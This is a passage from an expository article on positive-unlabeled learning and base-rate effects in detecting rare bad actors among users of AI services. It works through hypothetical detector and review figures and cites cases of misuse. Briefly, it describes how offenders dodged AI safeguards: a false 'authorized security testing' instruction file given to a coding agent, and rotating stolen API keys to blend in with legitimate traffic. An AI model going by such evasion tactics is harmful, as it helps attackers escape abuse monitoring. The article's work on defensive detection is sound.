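# Positive-unlabeled learning for finding rare bad actors among AI system users

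## The problem of a few known offenders and millions of unlabeled accounts

Positive-unlabeled learning is a branch of machine learning for data in which people have identified some members of one class, called "positive", and no members of the other. Everything else is "unlabeled", a mixture of undiscovered positives and true negatives. *Learning From Positive and Unlabeled Data*, a survey by Bekker and Davis (2020), gives medical records as an example, because doctors write down the diseases they diagnose but seldom the ones a patient does not have, and many people with diabetes have no diagnosis. An AI company looking for malicious users has the same kind of data. Its investigators have confirmed a small number of offenders, and nobody has examined the remaining millions of accounts. Here, a "bad actor" is a person or group using an AI system for serious, deliberate harm, and a "confirmed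 case" is an account that an investigation has judged to belong to one.

In August 2025 Anthropic described one such investigation. A criminal had used Claude Code, a version of its Claude model that writes and runs software, to steal data from at least 17 organizations, including healthcare providers and emergency services. Instead of encrypting the victims' files, as ordinary ransomware does, the criminal threatened to publish them, and according to Anthropic (2025) some of the ransom demands exceeded $500,000. Anthropic banned the accounts, shared technical indicators of the attack, and turned to a classifier, a program that sorts items into classes, usually by scoring each one, to find similar activity elsewhere on its service. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) states that the company "began developing a tailored classifier", while the shorter news page describes the classifier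 as already developed. Anthropic did not say how it trained the classifier, so the case doesn't show that the company uses positive-unlabeled learning. But the method is meant for the situation Anthropic was in, with one known operation and a need to find others like it among accounts it knew almost nothing about.

The company had no matching list of innocent accounts, and the extortion case suggests why such a list is hard to make. The criminal had given Claude Code a standing instruction file with a cover story about authorized security testing under official support contracts. A real security tester might write much the same file. To confirm that the tester's account was innocent, an investigator would have to check the contracts and read months of sessions, and the finding would not cover later sessions. Nobody spends that effort on an account that has given no cause for suspicion. *Focused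 PU learning from imbalanced data* (2026) gives a similar reason for the shortage of labels in fraud detection, where authorities lack the time and resources to investigate every possible case. An account without a flag has therefore either not been examined or only been passed over by an automated check.

### From a signal to a ban and an appeal

Large AI companies appear to confirm cases through broadly similar steps, starting with a signal of possible abuse. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) lists automated detection and user reports, and its *Threat Intelligence* page adds tips from partners and public sources. The inquiry in OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) began with a lead from WhatsApp and ended in bans on a network that very likely operated from Cambodia. Microsoft, which sells access to OpenAI's models through Azure, describes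 the automated stage in some detail. Classifiers rate the severity of harmful text in prompts and answers, and other software scores each customer's pattern of use based on frequency, severity and signs of intent, such as repeated attempts to get around the model's safeguards. Flagged material may then go to a second review, which is automated by default, with an employee stepping in when the automated review is not confident enough. When investigators take up a case, they work out what the user was doing and, where the evidence allows, who the user is. The company then warns the user, or suspends or bans the account. Microsoft emails the customer and, except in severe or recurring abuse, usually allows an explanation first. Anthropic lets banned users appeal, and OpenAI accepts appeals against warnings. The companies use what the investigators learned to improve the classifiers, and positive-unlabeled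 learning would be used at this step.

Most bans do not produce a confirmed case in the sense used here. Anthropic's *Transparency Hub* reports 11.4 million banned accounts for January to June 2026, but the company also bans people for opening an account from an unsupported location or for other breaches of its terms. Investigated cases are far fewer. OpenAI (2025) disrupted and publicly reported a little over 40 networks between February 2024 and October 2025. The two figures come from different companies and count different things (a network can hold many accounts, and a company may investigate more than it publishes), but only the second resembles a list of known offenders. Such a list is also not a representative sample. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) warns that its published cases "aren't typical misuse" and were chosen as the most notable and novel. Much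 of the theory assumes that confirmed cases are a random sample of all bad actors ("selected completely at random", or SCAR), and a company has to check this assumption before relying on it.

Overturned bans supply a few of the missing innocent examples, but these are unrepresentative because every account looked suspicious enough to ban and every owner appealed. They don't include ordinary users who draft emails and never trip a filter.

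Accounts also don't correspond one-to-one with bad actors. A single actor can control thousands of them: Anthropic counted more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts at the peak of one campaign to copy its models' reasoning, which it traced to Alibaba, the Chinese technology company. In another case, a politically motivated hacker ran a campaign for a month entirely on stolen API keys, the credentials that customers' software uses to access the model, so the traffic appeared under the names of the keys' rightful owners. An investigator who marks such an account as a confirmed case mislabels a victim as an offender. Standard positive-unlabeled learning doesn't account for this error because it assumes every positive label is correct.

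### Ordinary classification and anomaly detection

Bekker and Davis distinguish positive-unlabeled learning from ordinary supervised classification with two variables. The variable *y* is 1 if an account belongs to a bad actor and 0 if it does not, and *s* is 1 if the account is a confirmed case and 0 if it is not. The training data include *y* for every account in supervised classification but only *s* in positive-unlabeled learning. If *s* = 1 then *y* = 1, but if *s* = 0 the account may be innocent or may belong to a bad actor whom investigators have not identified.

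Treating *s* as if it were *y* labels every unconfirmed account innocent, which can make a classifier miss the more careful offenders. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Shomali, Freeman and colleagues, 2026) shows this problem in the search for American massage businesses that are fronts for commercial sex. Earlier researchers had labeled a business illicit if it appeared on Rubmaps, a review site for such places, and legitimate if it did not. Yet another team had found businesses that never appeared on Rubmaps but had signs of illicit activity in their Yelp reviews. A classifier trained on the Rubmaps labels learns that legitimate businesses stay off the site, so it will systematically miss the operators cautious enough not to advertise. The paper describes the general condition as one where "violations are discovered but compliance is never directly observed". An AI company that trained a classifier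 on "caught" against "not caught" would run the same risk, since the classifier would partly learn how people get caught.

A positive-unlabeled method may start from the same two sets of accounts, but it assumes that some unknown share of the unlabeled set is positive and adjusts the training, or the interpretation of the scores, to allow for that. Semi-supervised learning also combines labeled and unlabeled data, but it normally has labeled examples of every class, including innocent accounts.

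Anomaly detection learns what normal use looks like and flags departures from it. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (2026) applies this approach to customers who query a language model in order to clone it. The detector needs benign traffic for calibration but no examples of attacks, which helps where new methods of attack keep appearing. However, unusual use is often harmless, a fraudster who writes polite business emails all day may look normal, and someone has to verify that the calibration traffic is benign. *Applications of Positive Unlabeled (PU) and Negative Unlabeled (NU) Learning in Cybersecurity* (Dilworth and Gudla, 2024) compares two alternatives for network traffic. A defender can label the known attacks and leave the rest unlabeled, or label the known benign traffic and look for attacks in the rest. An AI company can usually list known attacks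 more easily than known benign traffic. But positive-unlabeled learning lacks anomaly detection's advantage with new kinds of attack, because a type of offender who resembles none of the confirmed cases will probably get a low score.

One could also train on the confirmed cases alone and look for accounts that resemble them, an approach known as one-class classification. Bekker and Davis explain that unlabeled accounts help because a region of the data with many of them and few confirmed cases is probably innocent. Suppose nine in ten confirmed extortionists write their tools in Python, a common programming language. A model trained only on extortionists can't learn whether this distinguishes them from other users. With the unlabeled pool, it can learn that Python is a weak sign, because the pool contains an enormous number of people who use it. Scanning thousands of strangers' remote-access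 systems for weaknesses, as the extortionist in the Anthropic case did, would be rare in the pool and common among the cases, so it would count for much more.

### Measuring a detector

Five rates describe a detector's performance, and a worked example makes them easier to tell apart. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) built a small classifier that reads a language model's internal activity as it works. It caught 93.1% of the harmful chunks in a test set from records of AI agents at work, at a setting that flagged at most 5% of the benign records used to calibrate it. Suppose a detector did as well on whole accounts, flagging 93% of those belonging to bad actors and 5% of the rest, and someone ran it on 1,000 accounts, 100 of which belonged to bad actors.

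| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad actors' accounts | 93 | 7 | 100 |
| Innocent accounts | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| Total | 138 | 862 | 1,000 |

The **base rate** is the share of all accounts that belong to bad actors, here 100 in 1,000, or 10%. Researchers in positive-unlabeled learning call it the class prior and write it α. The **flag rate** is the share of all accounts that the detector flags, 138 in 1,000, or 13.8%. **Recall** is the share of bad actors' accounts that the detector flags, 93 in 100. **Precision** is the share of flagged accounts that belong to bad actors, 93 in 138, or about 67%. The **false positive rate** is the share of innocent accounts that the detector flags, 45 in 900, or 5%.

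A false positive rate of 5% means that the detector flags 5% of innocent accounts, but the share of its flags that are wrong can be much higher. In the table, 45 of the 138 flagged accounts are innocent, so 33% of the flags are wrong. If 500 of the 1,000 accounts belonged to bad actors, the same detector would flag 465 of those and 25 innocent accounts, and 5.1% of its flags would be wrong. The share of wrong flags therefore depends on the base rate as well as on recall and the false positive rate, and for a given detector it rises as bad actors become rarer.

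A company can fill in only the bottom row of the table for its own users, because it knows how many accounts it flagged. Splitting the 138 into 93 and 45 would require investigating every flagged account, and splitting the 862 would require investigating everybody else. Alfano and colleagues could compute their rates because they had over a million labeled pieces of data from outside vendors and from automated red teaming, in which software attacks a model to provoke misuse. Without such labels, it is still possible to measure the flag rate and the recall among known offenders. When Shomali and colleagues ranked massage businesses by risk, the top 10% contained 53% of the known illicit operations, 5.3 times what a random tenth would contain. That amounts to a flag rate of 10% and a recall of 53% among known offenders. These figures do not show how many of the unlisted businesses in the top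 tenth are breaking the law.

### The running example

A hypothetical company has 10,000,000 accounts, of which 1,000 belong to bad actors, a base rate of 1 in 10,000. Its investigators have confirmed 100 of the 1,000. The figures are invented round numbers, chosen to make the arithmetic easy to follow.

The company does not know that there are 1,000 bad actors. It sees only the 10,000,000 accounts and the 100 confirmed cases, and it cannot tell from those two counts how many offenders it has missed. Bekker and Davis define the label frequency, *c*, as the share of bad actors' accounts that have become confirmed cases. In a single pool of accounts such as this one, they show that the share of all accounts that are confirmed cases equals α × *c*. In the example, α is 0.0001 and *c* is 0.1, but the company observes only their product, 0.00001, which is 100 accounts in 10,000,000. It would see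 the same 100 cases if there were 200 bad actors and investigators had caught half of them, or if there were 10,000 and investigators had caught one in a hundred.

The company randomly splits its confirmed cases, using 50 to train a detector and 50 to test it. The test accounts stay out of the training data because a detector can do well on accounts it has already seen by memorizing their details. The other 9,999,900 accounts are unlabeled, and 900 of them belong to bad actors. Those 900 are only about one in 11,000 unlabeled accounts, but they outnumber the known offenders in the training set by 18 to 1.

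If the detector flags 45 of the 50 held-back accounts, the company can estimate its recall at 90%, provided the confirmed cases resemble the offenders nobody has caught. The estimate is coarse because each account changes it by two percentage points. Precision is harder to estimate. All 50 accounts belong to bad actors, so the test cannot show how often the detector flags innocent ones.

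## How the base rate limits what a flag can mean

A detector can do well in a test and still be wrong about almost every real account it flags. In the 1,000-account example, where one account in ten belonged to a bad actor, 67% of the flags were correct. On the hypothetical company's platform, only one account in 10,000 belongs to a bad actor. The same detector would flag 930 bad actors' accounts and 499,950 innocent ones there, so about one flag in 540 would be correct.

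### Bayes' rule for flags

Bayes' rule is a theorem for reasoning backwards from evidence to its cause, in this case from a flag to the kind of account that received it. Bad actors hold a share α of all accounts and innocent people the remaining 1 − α, so correct flags fall on α × recall of all accounts and wrong flags on (1 − α) × false positive rate. Dividing the correct flags by all flags gives the precision:

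precision = (α × recall) / (α × recall + (1 − α) × false positive rate)

The denominator is the flag rate. A real company could only estimate α, which is 0.0001 in the running example.

Suppose the company builds a much better detector, with a recall of 80% and a false positive rate of 0.1%. It flags 800 of the 1,000 bad actors' accounts and 9,999 of the 9,999,000 innocent ones. Its precision is 800 out of 10,799, or 7.4%. Overall accuracy is a useless measure here, because the detector classifies 99.9% of all accounts correctly, while a program that flagged nobody would get 99.99% right.

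The next table gives the precision of a detector with 80% recall at three base rates and three false positive rates.

| Base rate | False positive rate 1% | False positive rate 0.1% | False positive rate 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 7.4% | 44% | 89% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.79% | 7.4% | 44% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.08% | 0.79% | 7.4% |

The same values recur along the diagonals because precision depends mostly on the ratio of the base rate to the false positive rate. If offenders become ten times rarer, the company needs a false positive rate ten times lower to keep the same precision. Recall matters much less. Catching all 1,000 bad actors instead of 800 would raise precision only from 7.4% to 9.1% if the false positive rate stayed at 0.1%. Cutting the false positive rate to 0.01% while still catching 800 would raise precision to 44%.

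Solving the formula for the false positive rate shows what a chosen precision demands:

false positive rate = (α × recall × (1 − precision)) / ((1 − α) × precision)

To reach 90% precision in the running example, the detector could wrongly flag only 89 of the 9,999,000 innocent accounts, a false positive rate of about 0.00089%, or one in 112,000.

A flag with 7.4% precision is still strong evidence, as the odds form of Bayes' rule shows. Before the flag, the odds that an account belongs to a bad actor are 1 to 9,999. The detector flags 80% of bad actors' accounts and 0.1% of innocent ones, so a flag is 800 times as likely on a bad actor's account. It therefore raises the odds to 800 to 9,999, or about 1 to 12.5, and the account still probably belongs to an innocent user. Whether a 7.4% chance justifies any action depends on how much harm a mistake would do.

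The company learns much less from the absence of a flag. The detector misses 200 bad actors among the 9,989,201 unflagged accounts, or about one in 50,000. Before the detector ran, the chance that an account belonged to a bad actor was only one in 10,000, so a clean result lowers it only a little.

### Intrusion alarms and polygraphs

Computer security researchers faced this problem well before AI companies did. Stefan Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000) considers a hypothetical small network with a couple of dozen users. The network produces 1,000,000 log records a day and has two intrusions a day, each of which affects about ten records, so the base rate is 2 in 100,000. Even if a detector caught every intrusion, it would need a false alarm rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be genuine. With 70% recall and the same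 false alarm rate, 58% would be genuine. At a false alarm rate of 1 in 1,000, the security officer would receive about 100 false alarms a day and at most two real ones. Axelsson concluded that a detector's usefulness is limited more by how well it suppresses false alarms than by how well it recognizes intrusions.

He then compared that requirement with published test results. The anomaly detectors had false alarm rates at least ten times too high. Some detectors that looked for known attack patterns came close to the target, but Axelsson left open whether they would do as well in real use. In the largest evaluation, which Lincoln Labs ran for DARPA, the US military's research agency, the testers tried new attacks without changing the background traffic to match. Axelsson suspected that this favored detectors that defined normal use too narrowly. An AI company faces a similar risk if it measures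 false positives on last year's customers and then launches a product that attracts different ones. Axelsson wrote that as much work remained to prove that detectors could not reach the standard as to prove that they could.

The US National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) works through a second case, a hypothetical population of 10,000 government employees that includes 10 spies. The committee assumed an accuracy index of 0.90, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, which was higher than it expected of real polygraphs. If examiners set the test to catch 8 of the 10 spies, 1,598 loyal employees also fail. If they make the test harder to fail, only 39 loyal employees do, but 8 of the 10 spies pass. Precision is 0.5% at the first setting and 4.9% at the second, so even the second would cast suspicion on about 20 loyal employees for each spy it caught.

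The committee also compared how a somewhat weaker polygraph, with an accuracy index of 0.80 and a threshold set to catch half of all liars, would perform in two populations. Of those who failed, 81% would be lying if the test were given to criminal suspects with an even chance of guilt, but only 0.4% if it were given to employees of whom one in 1,000 was lying. The National Research Council found that the base rate affected the ratio of false to true positives far more than the test's accuracy or threshold did. It advised agencies, if they screened at all, to use a failed test only to trigger a detailed investigation. It was equally worried that officials in several agencies appeared to believe a pass cleared a person of suspicion, when a pass added almost nothing to what was already known, that few employees are spies.

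### Many conversations per user

Axelsson's rates apply to events in a log, and the polygraph figures assume one test per person. An AI company may score every conversation, and a false positive rate per conversation greatly understates the risk to a person who has many of them. Suppose a detector wrongly flags 0.1% of innocent conversations and an innocent user has 200 conversations in a year. If the errors are independent, the user's chance of at least one flag is 1 − 0.999^200, or about 18%. If every customer of the hypothetical company had 200 conversations, about 1.8 million innocent people would be flagged. Even if the detector caught all 1,000 bad actors, only about one flagged account in 1,800 would belong to a bad actor. To keep the share of innocent users flagged in a year at 0.1%, the company would need an error rate of about one conversation in 200,000.

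It therefore matters whether a published error rate is per record or per user. Alfano and colleagues allowed 5% of benign records to be flagged. At that rate, again assuming independent errors, an innocent user with ten such records would have a 40% chance of at least one flag. A 5% false positive rate per record may be tolerable for a monitor that prompts a further automated check during a session, but it would be a terrible basis for judging accounts.

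Errors are seldom fully independent, though. The US public policy committee of the Association for Computing Machinery, a society of computer scientists, wrote to Congress about government plans to search records for signs of terrorism. In a well-known calculation, it estimated that a system wrong about 0.1% of records, run monthly on everyone in the country, could misidentify as many as 3 million citizens a year. Jensen, Rattigan and Blau (2003) replied in *Information Awareness* that a system tends to make the same mistakes each month, so the yearly figure could be up to ten times too high.

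An AI company can treat five flags on one user as five separate pieces of evidence only if the flags could be wrong for different reasons. A security tester whose work resembles an attack in January will probably do similar work in February. When errors repeat in this way, fewer innocent people are flagged, but those who are get flagged again and again. A rule that treats five flags as much stronger evidence than one would then pick out these people.

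### Errors that survive review

A second review of each flagged account clears most of the innocent users, but the share of bans that are wrongful can still be much higher than the reviewers' error rate. Suppose the company sends all 10,799 flagged accounts to reviewers who confirm 95% of the guilty ones and wrongly confirm 2% of the innocent ones. The company then bans 760 bad actors and 200 innocent users, so 21% of the bans are wrongful.

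Now suppose the platform has 100 bad actors instead of 1,000. The detector flags 80 of them and the reviewers ban 76. The number of innocent accounts has hardly changed, so the reviewers still ban 200 innocent users. This makes 72% of the bans wrongful, even though neither the detector nor the reviewers have become worse. The company would see its bans fall from 960 to 276 and might correctly conclude that abuse was declining, without noticing that most of the people it now bans are innocent.

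The National Research Council calls this arrangement serial testing, because each test runs only on the cases that the previous one flagged. If the tests are independent, their recalls multiply and so do their false positive rates. In the example, the combined recall is 76%, and the combined false positive rate is 0.1% × 2%, or one innocent account in 50,000. That rate is a fiftieth of the detector's alone, but still more than twice the maximum for 90% precision.

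### The case against mass screening

Some critics have concluded from this arithmetic that screening a whole population for rare offenders cannot work. The debate was sharpest in the United States after the attacks of September 11, 2001, when DARPA was funding the Total Information Awareness research program. Jensen and colleagues quote a *Scientific American* editorial about a hypothetical case in which the country has 1,000 terrorists and a data-mining system with a 99% success rate. The system would miss 10 of the terrorists and implicate 2.8 million innocent people. Security writer Bruce Schneier argued that false positives could never become rare enough for such a system, according to SmartData Collective's *Data Mining and Terrorism… Counterpoint*, which disputes the argument. A National Research Council committee later concluded that automated identification of terrorists is "neither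 feasible as an objective nor desirable as a goal" of technology development, according to Tunkelang's *NRC Report*. Munk (2017) states the objection about false positives in its title, *100,000 false positives for every real terrorist*.

*Effective Counterterrorism and the Limited Role of Predictive Data Mining* (Jonas and Harper, 2006) proposed starting from known suspects and following their connections instead. Federal authorities already suspected two of the September 11 hijackers and knew that they were in the United States. The two had lived together in San Diego, where one was in the telephone book, and other hijackers shared addresses, a credit card and a frequent flyer number. Ordinary investigation could have found many of these links without a statistical model. An AI company could similarly look for accounts that share a payment card or a device with a confirmed case. Positive-unlabeled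 learning instead flags users who behave like known offenders, even if they have no connection to them, which is the kind of inference Jonas and Harper distrusted.

The skeptics' arithmetic is correct for a system that tests everybody once and acts on every flag. Their stronger claim, that no system could have few enough false positives, is an empirical one that depends on how rare the offenders are and how distinctive their behavior is. A detector for one conspicuous behavior might make only one error per 112,000 accounts, while a detector for fraudulent intent in polite emails probably would not.

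### Replies and where they fail

One way to raise precision is to screen a smaller group in which offenders are more common. Suppose the hypothetical company runs its detector only on the 200,000 accounts that have used the model to probe remote computers, and 500 of the 1,000 bad actors are among them. The base rate in this group is 1 in 400. The detector now flags 400 bad actors' accounts and about 200 innocent ones, so precision rises from 7.4% to 67%. But it misses all 500 offenders outside the group, so overall recall drops to 40%.

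The gain comes entirely from the higher base rate, though some people credit it to the smaller number of tests. A government commission that recommended polygraphs only for the most sensitive FBI staff claimed that this would minimize the risk of false positives. The National Research Council objected that testing fewer people reduces the total number of false positives without making any single positive result more reliable. The US Department of Energy later cut its program from more than 20,000 employees to between 2,000 and 2,500, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy*. If spies are no more common among the 2,500 than among the 20,000, a failed test is no stronger evidence of spying than it was before. Similarly, 200,000 accounts chosen at random from the hypothetical platform would contain about 20 bad actors, and the detector's precision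 would still be 7.4%.

Selection can also raise the detector's false positive rate. The innocent people who probe remote computers are largely security professionals, who resemble attackers far more than the average customer does. If the detector's false positive rate within this group is 1% instead of 0.1%, it flags 1,995 innocent accounts and precision falls to 17%. A false positive rate measured on all customers is therefore a poor estimate of the rate among customers selected for looking suspicious.

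Another reply is to flag an account only when several signals agree. In his 2007 testimony to the US Senate, *The Privacy Implications of Government Data Mining Programs*, Taipale accepted that one pass with a 99.9% accurate classifier over 300 million people, 3,000 of them offenders, would produce about 100 false positives for each true one. But he argued that real systems work in stages and combine separate models of more common activities that precede an attack, such as identity theft or the use of front businesses. The odds calculation supports his argument if the signals are independent. Suppose a second signal appears on 80% of bad actors' accounts and 1% of innocent ones. Requiring both signals leaves 640 bad actors' accounts and 100 innocent ones, a precision of 86%. Recall drops from 80% to 64%, as it usually does in serial testing.

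A company that investigates an account when *any* of its detectors fires instead gains recall and loses precision. Two independent detectors, each with 80% recall and a 0.1% false positive rate, would together catch 96% of bad actors, but they would flag almost 20,000 innocent accounts and precision would fall to 4.6%. False positives accumulate across detectors just as they do across repeated tests of an account's conversations.

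Agreement between two signals helps much less when they are wrong about the same accounts. Suppose the second signal appears on 1% of all innocent accounts but on 30% of those that the first detector wrongly flagged, because both react to attack code and security testers write a lot of it. The two signals then agree on 3,000 innocent accounts, and precision is 18% instead of 86%. The company could not detect this from the two detectors' separate error rates.

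Connections between people can provide another kind of signal, which Jensen and colleagues tested in a simulation. They created 1,000 clusters of five people and made 2% of the clusters offenders. A simulated classifier scored each person, with offenders averaging 1.5 standard deviations higher than everyone else. Each person had four links, on average half of them inside the cluster. A second pass replaced each score with the average of that person's score and the scores of everyone linked to them. This beat the first pass at every threshold, because innocent people who scored high by chance usually had low-scoring neighbors.

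Jensen and colleagues offered this as an illustration and listed the conditions under which it would fail. Offenders who work alone have no guilty neighbors to raise their scores. Offenders who know about the method can avoid contact with one another or add misleading links. The simulation drew each person's error separately, while real errors tend to cluster. For example, the employees of a security firm may share an office network and a payment account and all write exploit code, so averaging scores across their links would reinforce the mistake of treating each of them as an offender. Offenders were also 200 times as common in the simulation as on the hypothetical platform, so the result shows that links can improve a ranking, but not that most people at the top of the platform's list would be offenders.

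The most modest reply is to use a flag only to decide whom to examine first, not as a verdict. Taipale wanted such systems to produce investigative leads and never proof of guilt. On the hypothetical platform, reviewers checking flagged accounts would find one bad actor in every 13 or 14 cases, compared with one in 10,000 if they picked accounts at random. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* makes a related proposal for computer networks. Acting on every signal is costly and ignoring all of them makes the detector useless, so the paper recommends that the operator wait for a time before responding.

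This use can work at low precision, but it needs a follow-up that is more accurate than the flag. In medicine, a doctor can often order a better test after a positive screen. The National Research Council found no such test to follow the polygraph. This use also needs reviewers who keep paying attention even though, at 7.4% precision, more than nine in ten flags are false. Axelsson knew of no experiments on security staff, but studies of operators in power stations, paper mills and ships suggested to him that people stop trusting an alarm well before half of its warnings are false.

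Reviewers can also share the detector's mistakes, especially if they read its reasoning first. *An Evaluation of Large Language Models for Detection of Malicious Python Packages (2026)* evaluated models that screened software for hidden malicious code. The models rarely missed a malicious package, but in 51% of the configurations tested, more than half of their flags were wrong, and the paper recommends that a person confirm every flag. However, 73.9% of the models' answers mixed real signs of malice with false ones, so a reviewer who trusts the reasoning in such an answer starts with the evidence that misled the model.

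The reviewers' 2% error rate in the two-stage example therefore has to hold for innocent accounts that the detector has flagged. If reviewers wrongly confirm 10% of those accounts, they ban 1,000 innocent users alongside the 760 bad actors, and 57% of the bans are wrongful. A company that tests its reviewers on ordinary customers will not discover this higher error rate, because the reviewers will clear nearly all of those customers.

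## Collecting confirmed cases and checking whom they represent

A company can train its next detector on the flagged accounts that reviewers confirm, but any mistakes the reviewers made then enter the training data too. In the two-stage review described earlier, the hypothetical company banned 760 bad actors and 200 innocent users. If it had added all 960 to its list of confirmed cases, about a fifth of the users on the list would have been innocent. A detector trained on an error-free list can still miss other offenders if the list contains only those who were easiest to catch.

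### Accounts, keys and people

An investigator who finds an attack in the logs knows which requests were sent, but needs more evidence to decide whom to label, because the same requests belong to several units at once.

| Unit | What it covers | How a label on it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| API key | All traffic that uses one credential | A thief may have sent the traffic |
| Account | Everything done under one login | One offender may hold hundreds of accounts |
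| Organization | All keys and accounts of one customer | A single employee may be responsible |
| End user | One user of a business customer's product | The AI company may know the user only as a code |
| Person or group | Everyone running the operation | Investigators often cannot identify them |

The difference matters when a key is stolen, because the misuse is real but the account holder is a victim. Anthropic described several such cases in September 2026. Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment, used one stolen key for about three weeks to attack other organizations, including a French retail chain. The politically motivated hacker mentioned earlier wrote a scanner that searched publicly available software packages for exposed keys and checked which ones worked, then rotated among them so that the attack traffic blended in with the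 owners' own.

Suppose a thief steals the API key of a business that runs a customer-service chatbot. The business sends 20,000 requests a day and the thief adds 400. If the AI company labels the whole account as a confirmed case, 98% of the requests it attributes to the attacker will be ordinary customer service, and a detector could learn to treat customer service as a sign of crime. It would be better to label only the thief's sessions and record the dates when the account was compromised. If investigators can't tell the thief's requests from the business's, they should leave the account out. The hypothetical company's 100 confirmed cases therefore include only accounts whose holders were the offenders.

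Business customers create a similar problem without any theft, because thousands of people may use a customer's product through a single account. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* recommends that these customers attach a "safety identifier" to each request, a string that stays the same for each end user. The customer makes it by hashing the user's name or email address, so that it does not directly identify the person. For visitors who have not logged in, the customer can send a session ID. When OpenAI is highly confident that an end user has broken its rules, it can block that identifier without affecting the customer's other users. It may otherwise act against the whole organization. An organization that repeatedly sends high-risk requests to GPT-5 gets an error and a warning email, and loses access to the model if the requests continue past a deadline, usually seven days. According to Vercel's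 *AI Gateway Safety Identifiers*, a guide to software that forwards requests to several AI companies, Anthropic and Meta can also receive such identifiers.

The reliability of a label on an identifier depends on the customer's practices. OpenAI does not require identifiers, a dishonest customer could invent a new one for each request, and a blocked user may open another account with the same customer. Mistaken blocks are also hard to reverse, since OpenAI says it currently cannot unblock an individual identifier.

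When one group holds many accounts, the company should also record which accounts belong together. Suppose ten of the 100 confirmed cases belong to one group. A random split would put about five in the training half and five in the test half, and the detector could do well in the test by recognizing that group's habits. Keeping all of a group's accounts in the same half avoids this.

### Criteria, certainty and label noise

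Investigators need written criteria for what counts as confirmed, and a risk score is a poor substitute. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, scored 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity. An account could get up to 35 points for the threat the actor posed (including intent, skill and efforts to avoid detection), up to 35 for how much the model could contribute to the harm, and up to 30 for actual or potential impact. Guru and colleagues added these parts instead of multiplying them so that a zero on one would not make the whole score zero. In their example, an inexperienced user experimenting with a coding agent accidentally produces an exploit that can spread by itself, and gets a substantial score despite having effectively no malicious intent.

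That suits the score's purpose of showing defenders where to pay attention. But the user in the example is not a bad actor, because the harm was not deliberate. In principle, an account with no points for threat could score 65, well above the study's average of 46.8. Parts of the score also come from Anthropic's safety classifiers and from Claude's grading of the actor's skill, so a detector trained on labels derived from the score would partly learn to reproduce those systems' judgments.

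A usable criterion specifies the conduct, the intent and the evidence required. For example, a company might require that the account holder sought help with an attack on a specific target that had not agreed to it, and that some evidence came from outside the conversation. A second investigator could then apply the criterion to the same case without seeing the first investigator's answer.

Investigators should record how certain they are of each case, since some will be clearer than others. Anthropic's threat reports use graded language, such as "suspected" affiliates or operators "likely residing" in a particular city, but mostly to describe who the actors were. A company building a detector needs separate grades for whether the misuse took place and whether the account holder was responsible. Whether the holder worked for a particular government matters much less. When several people judge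 the same case, the share who call it malicious can serve as a grade, as Kumagai, Iwata and colleagues (2026) point out in *AUC Maximization from Biased Positive-unlabeled Data with Confidence*.

Accepting only the most certain cases has a cost, because investigators tend to have the most evidence about conspicuous offenders. Accepting doubtful cases lets in innocent accounts, which statisticians call label noise. Jain, White and Radivojac (2016), in *Estimating the class prior and posterior from noisy positives and unlabeled data*, write β for the share of labeled cases that really are positive:

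β = (γ₁ × α) / (γ₁ × α + γ₀ × (1 − α))

γ₁ is the chance that a bad actor's account gets a label, and γ₀ is the chance that an innocent account does. On the hypothetical platform, γ₁ is 10% and α is 0.0001. The base-rate problem also affects the training data. If investigators wrongly confirm one innocent account in a million, the list gains ten innocent accounts and β is 91%. If they wrongly confirm one in 100,000, the list holds as many innocent accounts as guilty ones.

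Jain and colleagues developed algorithms that estimate α and β together, but the algorithms assume that the mislabeled accounts are typical of innocent accounts. An AI company would probably mislabel mostly people whose work resembles crime, such as security testers and fraud investigators. Ten wrongly labeled accounts spread across all kinds of customers would have little effect on a detector, but ten security testers could lead it to treat security testing as a sign of guilt. It would then send more testers to the reviewers, who would wrongly confirm some of them. Wrong labels among the held-back cases also distort the measured recall, which needs a separate correction.

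### Random and biased selection

Even if every label is correct, the company has to check whether the offenders it caught resemble the ones it missed. Under SCAR they do, because every bad actor has the same chance, *c*, of becoming a confirmed case. On the hypothetical platform, *c* is 10%.

Bekker, Robberechts and Davis (2018), in *Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption*, argue that most real data break this rule. A patient's record contains a diagnosis only if the patient saw a doctor, which depends on the severity of the symptoms and on social and economic circumstances. Kumagai and colleagues make the same point about security blocklists, which tend to contain well-known types of malicious data. A weaker assumption, "selected at random", allows the chance of getting caught to depend on features that the company can see. If *x* stands for an account's visible features, the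 labeling probability, or propensity score, is

e(x) = P(labeled | bad, x)

It is the chance that a bad actor whose account has features *x* becomes a confirmed case. An innocent account never gets a label if investigators make no mistakes, so an account needs to be bad and also to have been caught:

P(labeled | x) = e(x) × P(bad | x)

Under SCAR, e(x) is the same number *c* for everyone, so ranking accounts by their chance of having a label gives the same order as ranking them by their chance of being bad. If e(x) varies, the two orders can differ. Furmańczyk, Mielniczuk and colleagues (2022), in *Double logistic regression approach to biased positive-unlabeled data*, note that the chance of a label may be small even where the chance of being positive is large.

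The company can estimate only the left side of the formula from its data. If 1% of the accounts with certain features have labels, 10% of those accounts may be bad and investigators have caught a tenth of the bad ones, or all of them may be bad and investigators have caught one in a hundred. The company needs another assumption to separate the two factors. Furmańczyk and colleagues assumed that both factors follow logistic curves, a standard S-shaped form. They proved that the data then determine both curves but not which curve belongs to which factor, so even with this strong assumption, the company needs another one to tell them apart.

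The "selected at random" assumption also fails if the chance of getting caught depends on something outside the company's data. Anthropic first identified a Russian influence operation in the Central African Republic through a tip from investigators at All Eyes on Wagner. Whether outsiders notice such an operation depends partly on where its content appears and who is watching, and Anthropic may not be able to see either from the account's use of Claude.

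### The 832 banned cyber accounts

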